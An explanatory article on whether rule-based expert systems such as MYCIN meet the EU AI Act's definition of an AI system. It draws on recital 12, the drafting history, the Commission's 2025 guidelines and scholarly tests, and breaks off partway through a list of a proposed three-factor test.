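# Do rule-based expert systems count as AI under the EU AI Act?

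## What is an expert system, and why do people say the AI Act leaves it out?

An expert system is a computer program that stores specialists' knowledge as facts and if-then rules and uses a separate component, the inference engine, to draw conclusions from them. Researchers at Stanford University built early examples for chemistry and medicine in the 1960s and 1970s and called them artificial intelligence. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, amended in July 2026 by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for others and imposes transparency duties. The Act applies only to computer systems that meet the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1), as the European Commission points out in its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). A company that sells an expert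 system therefore needs to know whether its product meets that definition.

Some guides for businesses say flatly that the Act does not cover rule-based expert systems. Modulos, which sells AI-governance services, says in *AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2024) that expert systems and "pure rule-based logic" are out of scope because "they do not infer", and presents this as a clarification by the Commission. It updated the page in April 2026, more than a year after the Commission published its guidelines. Bauer Group, in *Scope*, a page still marked as unfinished, also places rule-based systems without a learning component outside the Act.

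Law firms have published softer versions of this claim. According to Linklaters, the Commission suggests that systems based on predefined rules are not AI because they do not learn, reason or model. Squire Patton Boggs writes on its blog, Privacy World, that AI systems "go beyond rule-based automation". Orrick, in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), describes inference as creating output without "being bound solely by human-defined rules". Hogan Lovells, in *What is an AI system?*, lists rule-based tools that lack learning capabilities among the exclusions. The Linklaters, Privacy World and Orrick pages don't mention expert systems by name, but a reader who remembers only one sentence from any of the four pages will probably conclude that a set of hand-written rules cannot be AI.

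### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

MYCIN is a good test of that idea because its developers documented it so fully. A Stanford team began work on it in 1972. According to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*, this expert system diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and dealt with their treatment. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the developers' own 1984 account, defines an expert system as an AI program that gives expert-level solutions to complex problems, that people can understand, and that takes in new knowledge easily.

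The first of its two main parts is the knowledge base, which stores facts and rules. Most of MYCIN's rules have the same form: if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence that C is true. Two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, supplied the medical knowledge. They stated rules at meetings, and Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, quickly built a working prototype that showed them what followed from those rules. The team called turning an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base "knowledge engineering". By 1984, MYCIN had about 500 rules.

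The second part, the inference engine, is a general procedure for applying rules to the facts of a case and chaining the results together. It contains no medical knowledge, so a doctor could correct a rule without changing the engine. The developers wrote that no earlier AI program had used so much specialised knowledge so clearly separated from the inference procedures.

Three rules are enough to show the engine at work. They are invented for illustration, in MYCIN's style:

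1. If the symptoms began more than two days after admission, the patient caught the infection in hospital.
2. If the patient caught the infection in hospital and the bacterium is rod-shaped, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Pseudomonas*.
3. If the patient has serious burns, there is evidence of strength 0.5 that it is *Pseudomonas*.

In forward chaining, the engine starts from the known facts. It applies rule 1 to the dates of admission and first symptoms, and concludes that the patient caught the infection in hospital. That conclusion becomes a new fact, which the engine uses with the shape of the bacterium to apply rule 2.

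MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which works in the opposite direction. The engine starts from a goal, here the identity of the bacterium, and looks for rules that could establish it. It finds rules 2 and 3. Rule 2 requires a hospital infection, which nobody has entered, so the engine makes that a new goal, finds rule 1, and prompts the doctor for the dates. The logic is the same in both directions, but a backward-chaining program requests evidence as needed.

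Now suppose that all the conditions hold. Two rules support one diagnosis, and the engine has to combine them. The strengths 0.6 and 0.5 are what the MYCIN team called certainty factors, numbers attached to a rule's conclusion, positive for evidence in favour and negative for evidence against. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 account, the developers give the formula for two positive factors X and Y:

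combined certainty = X + Y × (1 − X)

With the figures above, this is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The first rule leaves the conclusion 0.4 short of full certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. The order of the rules makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) is also 0.8.

When the evidence conflicts, the engine instead adds the two factors and divides the sum by one minus the smaller of their absolute values. A further rule that counted against *Pseudomonas* with a factor of −0.5 would reduce 0.8 to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Doubt about the facts also weakens a rule's contribution. If the doctor were only 0.5 certain that the bacterium was rod-shaped, rule 2 would contribute half its strength, 0.3, and the total without the contrary rule would be 0.65.

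The certainty factors are not probabilities. The team first tried to interpret them that way but gave up, and they conceded that the model had theoretical weaknesses. For example, many weak rules supporting the same conclusion push the total towards 1 very quickly. The team kept the model because MYCIN's decisions were good.

How MYCIN arrived at the 0.8 matters for the legal question. People wrote the 0.6, the 0.5 and the formula, and the program worked out the 0.8 from the facts of this patient's case. The field calls this inference, hence the term "inference engine". But people wrote everything the program relied on, and MYCIN did not learn its rules from patient records. Someone who thinks the Act covers expert systems will stress the inference, while someone who thinks it leaves them out will stress that the rules came from people, not from data.

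### The definition in Article 3(1)

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) prints the Act with the July 2026 changes marked, and there are none to the definition of an AI system. The definition has seven elements, and a program like MYCIN fairly clearly meets most of them.

| Element of Article 3(1) | Explanation | A program like MYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | It runs on machines | Yes |
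| "varying levels of autonomy" | It has some independence from human involvement | Yes: it works out its advice once it has the answers it needs |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It may teach itself while in use | No, but this element is optional |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | It works towards some goal | Yes: to identify the infection and suggest a treatment |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | It has the capability to infer | The disputed element |
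| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Examples of outputs | Yes: recommendations |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The output can affect the setting in which the system operates | Yes: a doctor may treat the patient accordingly |

MYCIN depends on a doctor to answer its questions, but under the Commission's guidelines that kind of dependence does not rule out autonomy. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that the guidelines use an expert system as their example of a program that needs manual inputs and is still autonomous.

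A system that never changes by itself can still be an AI system, because the legislators wrote "may" in the third row. This answers the common argument that rule-based systems cannot be AI because they don't change by themselves. The remaining question is what "infers" means. Article 3 does not define the word, so readers have to look to recital 12 for what the legislators meant.

### Two passages of recital 12

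Recital 12, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, explains the definition of an AI system. Two of its sentences, as published on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, support different readings of that definition.

The first comes near the beginning and states that the definition should separate AI systems from simpler traditional software, and should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Natural persons are human beings, not companies or other legal persons. Taken by itself, the quoted phrase seems to describe MYCIN, because physicians and programmers defined all of its rules.

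Three sentences later, the text lists two families of techniques that give a system its capability to infer. One is machine learning, in which a system learns from data how to reach its objectives. The other is "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which infer from "encoded knowledge" or from a symbolic description of the task. This also seems to describe MYCIN, and more exactly, because its knowledge base is encoded knowledge and its inference engine infers from it.

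According to the next sentence, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Because of the "or", a system that reasons without learning would satisfy it. MYCIN's developers drew much the same contrast forty years earlier, when they distinguished AI from "data-processing procedures" and described its methods as qualitative reasoning with judgmental rules.

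A recital is one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, in which the legislators give their reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendment, states the usual position that a recital has no binding force by itself but guides authorities and courts when they interpret the articles.

The European Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989) that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule but cannot itself be one. The case concerned how soon after slaughter a German trader had to put beef into storage to earn a subsidy. The general rule allowed six days, and several temporary regulations had extended this to ten. The German version of a later regulation still had a recital about adapting the time limit, but its articles contained no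 such change, so the Court applied the six-day limit.

Nine years later, in *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the Court went further. Sweden wanted to keep out semen from Belgian Blue bulls that Belgium had accepted for breeding under EU tests, and a Swedish court asked whether a recital about avoiding "impairment of the pedigree" allowed Sweden to do so. The Court held that it did not, because a preamble has no binding force and nobody can rely on it to depart from the act's provisions.

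A software company that relies on the sentence about human-defined rules still has to argue that its product does not "infer" within the meaning of Article 3(1). The sentence is evidence of what "infer" means, not an exemption in itself. The sentence about logic- and knowledge-based approaches is also evidence of what "infer" means and has the same rank, so it cannot by itself make every expert system an AI system.

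### Where the claim comes from

People who say the Act leaves expert systems out rely on the first passage and ignore the second. The clearest example is Modulos' page, which paraphrases Article 3(1), picks out "infers" as the key word, and then says that rule-based software that does not learn from data is outside the Act. The page never mentions logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and the techniques it lists as covered are all forms of machine learning or hybrids with learned components. Its rule of thumb is to assume that a system is covered if it generates outputs "not pre-specified by a human programmer", a test that MYCIN's 0.8 would arguably pass.

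The law firms' pages are more balanced than their most quotable lines suggest. Privacy World contrasts AI with rule-based automation but also lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that enable inference. Orrick lists them too, and mentions "expert-defined rules" as something an AI system may use to make decisions. *What Is an AI System, Actually?*, from the newsletter AI Law Decoded, quotes the exclusion and then gives expert systems as an example of logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

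The two passages need not conflict. If human authorship of the rules were enough to exclude a system, the second passage would lose most of its content, because people encode the knowledge in a classic expert system. The first passage can instead be read as covering programs that merely carry out steps their authors laid down, as "automatically execute operations" suggests, and the second as covering programs that reason from stored knowledge. On this reading, a payroll program with a hundred if-then rules does not count as AI just because MYCIN also used if-then rules.

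Recital 12 contains better support for the claim than its proponents usually cite. It also connects the capability to infer with a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". MYCIN derived conclusions, but it is far from obvious that it derived a model or an algorithm. Scholars disagree about what a system must do to "infer", so the claim depends on the meaning of that word and needs much more support than the observation that people wrote the rules.

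Recitals are not binding, but the binding text of the Act leaves room for AI without machine learning. The amending regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, contains a new version of Article 10(6), which deals with the data requirements for high-risk AI systems, the ones that carry the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban. For systems developed without "techniques involving the training of AI models", only the testing data have to meet the Act's quality criteria. This provision would be pointless if every AI system had to learn from data.

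The same regulation added Annex XIV, a list of codes for types of AI system. Under the heading "Symbolic AI and expert systems", code AIH 0101 covers AI systems based on "expert and knowledge-based systems". The EU uses these codes to record which kinds of AI system an outside assessment body is competent to check. The codes apply only to software that already counts as an AI system, so the annex contains no test for whether a particular expert system does. But the legislators probably wouldn't have created a code for AI systems based on expert systems if they believed there could be none.

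## What do the drafting history and the Commission's guidelines say about expert systems?

In the Commission's original proposal of 21 April 2021, the definition of AI explicitly included expert systems. Article 3(1) covered software developed with one or more of the techniques in Annex I, which had three entries: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including knowledge bases, inference engines, symbolic reasoning and expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods. The definition did not yet contain the word "infers", so MYCIN would have qualified without any argument about what that word means.

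### How the exclusion got into the text

The sentence about human-defined rules came later, from the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments negotiate legislation. The Council wrote several drafts, all titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. In the November 2021 draft, Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, required an AI system to work out how to reach its objectives "through learning, reasoning or modelling". Slovenia wanted to exclude traditional software that people do not normally regard as AI. Its draft kept the idea of a list of techniques, and its recital on the definition did not yet include the sentence about human-defined rules.

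The Council of the European Union's draft of September 2022, written under the Czech presidency, already contained a blunter version of today's sentence: a system using rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" should not count as an AI system. The presidency had also removed Annex I.

The Council of the European Union kept expert systems in its text but moved the list of techniques from the annex to the recitals. Its negotiating text of November 2022, which the member states' representatives had approved unanimously, has the exclusion in recital 6. Recital 6b then describes systems with a knowledge base, "usually encoded by human experts", and an inference engine that extracts new information from it by operations such as matching or chaining. This description fits MYCIN reasonably well, and the recital lists expert systems among its examples.

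This is the best historical evidence against the claim that human authorship of the rules is enough to put a system outside the Act. The governments approved the exclusion in the same document as a description of AI in which human experts write the knowledge base, so they could hardly have meant the exclusion to cover everything with human-written rules. However, the document was the Council's opening position for its negotiations with the European Parliament, which also had to agree to the final Act, so it can't prove what both institutions meant in 2024.

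The final wording came largely from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which revised its own definition of an AI system in November 2023. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the EU was expected to adopt the new definition, and the EU did so almost word for word. Both definitions require a system that runs on machines, works towards some objective and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The main difference is that the OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence about how AI systems vary, whereas the EU put them in the definition itself.

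Neither definition names any technique. The Council's long recitals disappeared too, and only a short description of machine learning and of logic- and knowledge-based approaches remains in recital 12 of the Act. The legislators more likely dropped expert systems to shorten the text than because they had changed their minds about the technique. They dropped all the examples, including deep learning, and nobody thinks that deep learning is therefore outside the Act.

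### The OECD on hand-built systems

Because the EU borrowed the OECD's wording, the OECD's explanation of it is relevant, although it has no legal force in the EU. The OECD published an explanatory memorandum in March 2024 (OECD, 2024). *What is AI?*, an OECD blog post that gives its authors' own views, covers the memorandum's main points and quotes it at length.

The memorandum treats symbolic or knowledge-based systems as one of the main types of AI. They rely on explicit descriptions of variables and the relations between them, which people or machines may produce. A system that reasons about manufacturing, for example, might have variables for factories, goods and workers. The memorandum uses a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop" to show how an AI system can have an objective, such as avoiding accidents, that its developers never wrote down.

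This also bears on the better argument for excluding MYCIN, that it derived conclusions but no model or algorithm. According to the memorandum, "infer how to generate outputs" refers partly to the building phase, in which a model is derived from inputs or data. Although that sounds like machine learning, the memorandum also allows for models that people develop manually, and it counts knowledge, rules and code among the inputs that humans supply during development. On this view, an expert system does have a model, built by its knowledge engineers.

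According to the blog, when people build a symbolic system by hand, the knowledge engineer is the source of part of its intelligence, and the system may contribute the rest through complex reasoning. The blog's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers gave it the rules of chess, which were enough for making legal moves, but finding good ones depended largely on reasoning about how the game might continue.

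Not all of this applies to the AI Act. The OECD meant its definition to include simple systems as well as complex ones, and its experts expected governments to narrow it for particular purposes. The EU did so in recital 12, which states that the Act's definition should not cover simpler traditional software.

### Where the guidelines include expert systems

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the definition. Three paragraphs of the text it adopted on 29 July 2025 support including expert systems.

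Paragraph 18 has the narrowest effect because it settles only one element of the definition, autonomy. The Commission accepts there that an expert system can depend on human input and still be autonomous.

Paragraph 39 of the European Commission's guidelines deals with inference, the disputed element. It explains that logic- and knowledge-based systems, instead of learning from data, "learn from knowledge" that human experts have encoded as rules, facts and relationships. They apply formal logic, predefined rules or ontologies (structured descriptions of the concepts in a field) to new situations. The Commission names expert systems as one of these approaches and gives early medical diagnosis systems as a "prominent example". These encode the knowledge of a range of medical experts and draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. The description closely matches MYCIN, though the Commission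 does not name it.

The list of techniques in paragraph 39 of the Commission's 2025 guidelines is the same as the Council's list in recital 6b. Its first six items, from knowledge representation to expert systems, also appear in the same order in the Commission's 2021 annex. The seventh, search and optimisation methods, was in a different entry of that annex, beside the statistical approaches, and the Council added it to the logic- and knowledge-based family. The legislators cut the list from the law, but the Commission restored it in the guidelines, which suggests that the Commission did not see the cut as a change of substance.

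The third passage, paragraph 59, summarizes how AI systems differ from other software. The Commission says AI systems can generally generate more nuanced outputs, for example by using patterns learned in training "or by using expert-defined rules to make decisions". Here the Commission presents both expert-written rules and machine learning as features that distinguish AI.

The Commission also cites ISO/IEC 22989, an international technical standard that defines inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises. According to a note in the standard, a premise in AI can be a fact or a rule. MYCIN was inferring in this sense when it combined a rule about hospital infections with the dates in a patient's file. However, the Commission says only that the standard is compatible with recital 12, and elsewhere it ties "infers how to" mainly to the way a system is built.

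### The four exclusions

The guidelines then describe four categories of software outside the definition. Paragraph 41 introduces them with the cautious statement that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but "may nevertheless" fall outside the definition, because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

| Category and paragraphs | Examples | The Commission's reason |
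|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimisation (42–45) | A model that speeds up weather forecasts by approximating cloud physics; a satellite network that predicts traffic to allocate bandwidth | The system makes an established method run better but does not adjust a decision-making model "in an intelligent way" |
| Basic data processing (46–47) | A database search for last month's buyers of a product; an ordinary spreadsheet; a dashboard of sales figures | The system follows fixed instructions or presents data, without learning, reasoning or modelling |
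| Classical heuristics (48) | A chess program that uses the minimax method | The system applies predefined rules and may adapt and generalise less well than one that learns |
| Simple prediction (49–51) | Using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's; always predicting the historical average share price | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

Two of these categories have little to do with expert systems, so they don't help a company whose product applies a medical rule base. The examples of mathematical optimisation mostly use machine learning to speed up a calculation, and simple prediction relies on averages.

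The exclusion for basic data processing matters much more, because paragraph 46 contains the phrase that best supports the popular claim that rule-based systems are excluded. The European Commission writes that basic data processing systems "operate based on fixed human-programmed rules". This describes MYCIN, whose rules were programmed by humans and fixed while it ran. But the sentence adds a second condition, "without using AI techniques, such as machine learning or logic-based inference", which a system that applies fixed rules by logic-based inference does not meet. A summary that stops after "rules" makes an exclusion of simple software appear to cover all rule-based software.

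The same paragraph requires that the system do no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its life cycle. All the examples fit this. A database that lists everyone who bought a certain product in the last month retrieves records that match a condition, but it doesn't draw a conclusion and then use it to reach another. The Commission never explains how much logic a program must contain before its rules amount to "logic-based inference", so the paragraph is clear about spreadsheets and expert systems but not about the software in between.

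The exclusions are less categorical than a table suggests. The Commission writes in paragraphs 42 and 49 that certain systems "fall outside" the definition, but it uses only "may" in paragraph 41. In paragraphs 61 and 62 it rules out any automatic determination or exhaustive list and asks for an assessment of each system's architecture and functionality. This applies to the inclusions as well, so a product's status under the Act does not depend on whether its vendor calls it an expert system or a "business rules tool".

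### Where the guidelines contradict themselves

The worst conflict in the guidelines is between paragraphs 39 and 48. Paragraph 39 includes search methods among AI techniques, but paragraph 48 gives a chess program built around minimax, a search method, as its example of a system that may not be AI. Such a program looks ahead through its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, scores the resulting positions with a formula, and chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent plays well. Deep Blue used a far more elaborate version of this method. The OECD blog post uses Deep Blue to show how a hand-built AI system can reason, while the Commission lists the same kind of program among the exclusions.

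The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noticed the problem on its blog, Data Protection Report, when the guidelines first came out. The Commission seems to exclude classical heuristics because they rely on rules rather than data-driven learning, but paragraph 39 includes several approaches that do the same. The firm concludes that the guidelines have "replicated and magnified" the contradictions of recital 12. It suggests that the principle behind the examples is that basic rules are excluded and complex rules are included, whether or not humans wrote all of them. That principle fits spreadsheets and MYCIN, but not a strong chess program.

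A company could use paragraph 48 to argue that its expert system is outside the Act. The Commission defines classical heuristics as experience-based methods for finding approximate solutions, often with rules. MYCIN's judgmental rules, with certainty factors that physicians estimated from experience, come close to that definition. The argument would probably fail for a medical expert system, since paragraph 39 mentions such systems specifically and paragraph 48 does not. It might be stronger for a scheduling or game-playing program. The company would also have to explain why a lack of adaptability should matter, when the Commission accepts in paragraph 23 that adaptiveness is optional.

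In a passage about self-driving cars in paragraph 55, the Commission contrasts AI with systems that typically rely on existing data or on rules laid down in advance, and gives "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" as an example. Yet in paragraph 39, it treats early medical diagnosis programs as a prominent example of AI. The word "certain" makes it possible to reconcile the two paragraphs. Some products sold as medical expert systems may only compare a reading with a threshold, and the Commission may have meant those. But it gives no criterion for telling which expert systems are AI. The only difference it mentions is that the non-AI systems can't handle as much complexity as a self-driving car, and if that were the test, the programs in paragraph 39 would fail it too.

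In paragraph 42, the Commission suggests that a system's use "in consolidated manner for many years" could indicate that it does not go beyond basic data processing. The Commission offers this only as a possible indication, and only when discussing optimisation methods, so it is not a general rule that old techniques are exempt. Expert systems are decades old, and those the Commission includes in paragraph 39 are expressly of an "early generation". Neural networks, the basis of modern machine learning, are older still. Age is a poor indication anyway, because how long a program has been in use has no bearing on whether it reasons.

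### The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' criticism

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human-rights organisation, made this objection on 7 February 2025, the day after the guidelines appeared. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it called the reasoning about long use "bizarre". It was equally critical of paragraph 49, where the Commission excludes some systems that technically use machine learning "due to" their performance.

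A further objection is that paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines conflicts with recital 12. Under the recital, a system that can infer goes beyond basic data processing, and ICCL adds that learning, reasoning or modelling would each be enough. Yet paragraph 42 describes models that can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, which should be impossible under the recital's wording. ICCL does not discuss expert systems, but its reading would support counting them as AI.

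ICCL's remaining point is about logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Paragraph 42 mentions it among the "traditional, well established optimisation methods". ICCL argues that the exclusion applies only where the aim is to improve an optimisation, and that the Act covers logistic regression when an authority uses it to decide who gets public benefits. Data Protection Report read the same paragraph as good news for banks and insurers, because it could take many credit-scoring and underwriting systems out of the Act. The drafting history supports ICCL's reading, since the Council's 2022 text listed logistic regression as an example of machine learning. That a civil-liberties group and a law firm drew such different conclusions from one paragraph supports the complaint that the guidelines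 lack clarity.

The criticism did not change the text. The European Commission had approved the content of its 6 February 2025 version, but that version was formally a draft, so the Commission could have revised it before adoption. The passages on long use, performance, regression and the chess program are the same in the July version.

### What weight the guidelines have

The European Commission acknowledges in paragraph 7 that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, which it may do in cases already pending. The Commission also says in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) that it will update the guidelines as necessary in light of practical experience, new questions and new use cases.

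National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, because no other official explanation is as detailed. The guidance on expert systems is also better than its contradictions suggest. Paragraph 39 is specific and agrees with recital 12 and the drafting history, while the passages that contradict it are about chess, self-driving cars and regression. But the guidelines are an opinion that a court may reject, so a company that leaves its rule-based product off its AI Act inventory because of paragraph 48 is taking a risk, as is a regulator that relies on paragraph 39.

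## Where is the line between an expert system and ordinary rule-based software?

The European Commission's guidelines leave open how much logic a program needs before its rules count as "logic-based inference". Scholars, lawyers and Dutch public bodies have drawn the line in different places. An invented example helps show where they disagree.

### One benefit rule, built three ways

Suppose a town pays a heating allowance to residents who have a low income or a young child. The decision depends on three yes/no conditions: residence, low income and young child. That makes eight possible cases, few enough for a person to write every answer on an index card, and the town pays in three of them.

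The town could build this as a fixed calculator. A programmer would write one line of code that approves payment if the applicant lives in the town and has a low income or a young child.

It could also put the rule into an inference engine, with three entries in the knowledge base:

1. If the applicant has a low income, the household is in need.
2. If the applicant has a young child, the household is in need.
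3. If the household is in need and the applicant lives in the town, pay.

The engine reaches its answer by chaining rule 1 or 2 to rule 3.

The town could also use machine learning. A developer gives a learning program several thousand past decisions by caseworkers, and the program builds a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in "pay" or "refuse". The developer then freezes the tree so it doesn't change in use. If the past decisions cover all eight cases and contain no mistakes, the tree gives the same answers as the other two programs.

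All three programs give the same answer for any given applicant, so a test based only on the answers, or only on the harm they could do, can't distinguish the programs. The test has to be based on where the rules came from or how the program gets from the rules to an answer.

### Inferring an answer or inferring how to answer

The simplest test is whether people wrote the rules. They did in the first two programs, so by this test only the third is AI. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues came close to this test in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), before the Commission published its guidelines. In their view, the Act does not cover traditional rule-based systems written by people, even if they are complex and their use is risky. They rely on the word "how" in Article 3(1). An AI system has to infer *how* to generate its outputs, so inferring the outputs themselves is not enough.

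They illustrate this with four programs. A Java compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, is outside the Act however complicated its logic. A system that has learned from data how to decide asylum cases is covered. The other two are asylum systems that use only logic. One first infers a method for deciding a case and then applies it, which makes it AI. The other is not AI because it applies human-defined rules directly to the facts. The town's engine does the same with its three rules, so on this reading it is outside the Act, like the calculator.

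However, the authors doubt that a purely logic-based system that infers its own method could exist, and some logicians they asked did not support the idea. If they are right, almost no systems would fall under recital 12's logic- and knowledge-based approaches. In a footnote, they add that expert systems that draw inferences "in an elaborate way from an extensive knowledge base" might be an exception, which future legal interpretation will have to settle. MYCIN, with its 500 rules, is a good candidate for that exception, unlike the town's three rules. So even on this strict reading, the Act may cover some expert systems.

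There is a good reason to read recital 12 strictly. One could argue that every program infers from a symbolic representation of its task, so if those words in the recital had their widest meaning, the Act would cover all software.

The strongest textual argument for excluding expert systems is the same recital's phrase about deriving models or algorithms "from inputs or data", which the word "and" joins to obtaining outputs. If a system must do both, the town's engine doesn't qualify as AI, and arguably neither does MYCIN. This argument is better than the bare authorship test because it gives a reason for authorship to matter, namely that a system has nothing left to derive if people have supplied the whole model.

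The answer is in the recital's next sentence, which includes knowledge-based approaches among the techniques "that enable inference while building an AI system". The legislators evidently thought that encoding knowledge was one way to give a system the ability to infer. The phrase "inputs or data" also leaves room for the OECD's view that people can build a model by hand from knowledge and rules.

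Supporters of exclusion could reply that the knowledge-based category would still include other software if classic expert systems were left out. Planning software, for example, takes a symbolic description of a task and works out a sequence of steps that nobody wrote. This fits one half of the recital's description, "symbolic representation of the task", but excluding expert systems makes the other half, "encoded knowledge", hard to explain. Exclusion also conflicts with the Commission's use of expert systems as an example. The case for including them is stronger, but a court that disagreed could rely on the word "and".

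### Measuring how much comes from data

Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, replace the yes/no question with a scale. It ranks systems by how far data shape the way they turn inputs into outputs:

| Level | What the data do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: people fix the whole procedure | Hard-coded rules |
| 1 | Set the numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression |
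| 2 | Select among options that people listed | Automatic choice of variables |
| 3 | Construct the procedure itself | Decision trees and rule learning |
| 4 | Also determine the features the system works with | Neural networks |

According to the paper, level 0 is certainly outside the Act, levels 3 and 4 are inside, and levels 1 and 2 are unclear. The town's calculator is at level 0 and its learned tree is at level 3, though the tree's level is open to argument. According to a footnote about cut-off points, a system may drop to level 2 if it has only a few options, which somebody could list in advance. Eight cases with two possible answers each allow only 2^8 = 256 different rules, so one could say that the learning program just picked a rule from a list.

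Poretschkin and Naeven say that their scale applies to learning systems and does not address logic- and knowledge-based approaches, though they mention that extending it to symbolic AI would be interesting. The scale is therefore not a basis for putting the engine version at level 0 as well, even though its rules are hard-coded, or for concluding that no expert system is AI. A company that sells an expert system can't rely on their certainty about level 0.

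The paper also includes a realistic counterpart to the town's three programs. The authors used data on 150,000 borrowers to build two scorecards for predicting serious payment delays. For the first, decision trees chose the cut-off points for each variable and an automatic procedure chose the variables. For the second, people made both choices. Logistic regression then set the weights in both scorecards.

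The two scorecards gave similar results. A borrower with no recent payments 30 to 59 days late got 8 points on either one. One such payment lowered the score by 13 points on the first and 14 on the second, and two or more lowered it by 28 and 29. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks borrowers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.8517 and the second 0.8502. Yet the first is a level 3 system and the second is level 1, so the Act could cover one but not the other. The authors add that an expert who replaces the tree's cut-off points with new ones "destroys the capability to infer".

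Villalobos-Quesada turns the seven elements of the definition into a checklist in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (2026), but finds no usable threshold either. Most of the elements exclude very little. A spell checker, tax calculator or appointment scheduler that runs entirely on human-defined rules would meet four of the seven, and a fifth, adaptiveness, is optional. The classification therefore depends on autonomy and inference, and neither the Act nor the Commission explains how much of either a system needs.

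Villalobos-Quesada applies the checklist to SPIDeRR, a system that estimates the probability of rheumatic diseases from a patient's answers to a questionnaire. Researchers chose the variables, training set the weights, and the model does not change after training. It inferred during development, but in use it only carries out a calculation that a person could do by hand. The paper reaches no firm conclusion about whether SPIDeRR is an AI system. The town's frozen decision tree is much like SPIDeRR in these respects. The Commission accepts that a system need not show every element of the definition throughout its life cycle, which supports counting both as AI systems.

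Whether a person could do the calculation by hand is a poor way to classify expert systems. MYCIN's 0.8 took one line of arithmetic, but the difficult part was finding which rules applied to the patient.

Autonomy doesn't settle where the line is either. The European Commission says autonomy goes "hand in hand" with inference, and a system has some independence if it can produce an output that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". The town's index card would fail this test, because an official wrote down every answer. But Poretschkin and Naeven point out that the phrase could mean two things. If it excludes all systems with human-defined rules, the autonomy test only repeats the question about inference. If it just means that the system runs without human help, ordinary software passes too.

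### Purpose and the three-factor test

Krönke, a legal scholar whose argument Hermanns and colleagues summarise, reasons from the purpose of the Act. He considers it an open question whether the Act covers complex rule-based systems and, if so, how complex they must be. He thinks it should cover them because they can carry risks typical of AI, such as a lack of transparency.

The town's example supports his argument once more conditions are added. Thirty yes/no conditions produce about 1.07 billion cases (2^30), which would take 34 years to write out at one per second. If the rules contain exceptions to exceptions, officials may not be able to predict the effect of changing one. A wrongful refusal also harms an applicant just as much when people wrote the rules.

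But the number of cases is a bad measure of complexity. The rule "pay only if all thirty conditions are met" also has 1.07 billion cases, yet anyone can predict its answer in every case. Opacity doesn't depend on the technique either, since the town's learned tree is as easy to understand as its calculator. Article 3(1) also does not mention opacity. Villalobos-Quesada notes that risk, transparency and explainability currently play no part in the definition, and suggests studying whether they should. Krönke gives a reason to read "infers" broadly, but no way to tell which rule-based systems the word covers.

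*What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, comes closer to his view. It warns that excluding rule-based systems, particularly those that include results from statistics or machine learning, could allow regulatory arbitrage, meaning that a company picks a technique to escape the law. The town, for example, could train a tree, read off its rules and type them into a calculator. Recital 12 offers some protection, because its exclusion covers only rules defined "solely" by people. Meinel and colleagues would prefer a test based on "limited controllability" to one based on technical complexity. That might not separate the town's programs either, since an official could edit the frozen tree about as easily as the hand-written rules.

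The jurist Christiane Wendehorst and the AI researcher Bernhard Nessler tried to avoid a single dividing feature. They proposed a "three-factor approach" in a law journal article, which the University of Vienna's *The definition of „AI system" under the new AI-Act* (2024) announced. The European Law Institute, an organisation that works on improving European law, submitted their proposal to the Commission's consultation on the guidelines, as it reports in *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on the AI Act* (2024). The factors, as listed in the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025), are:

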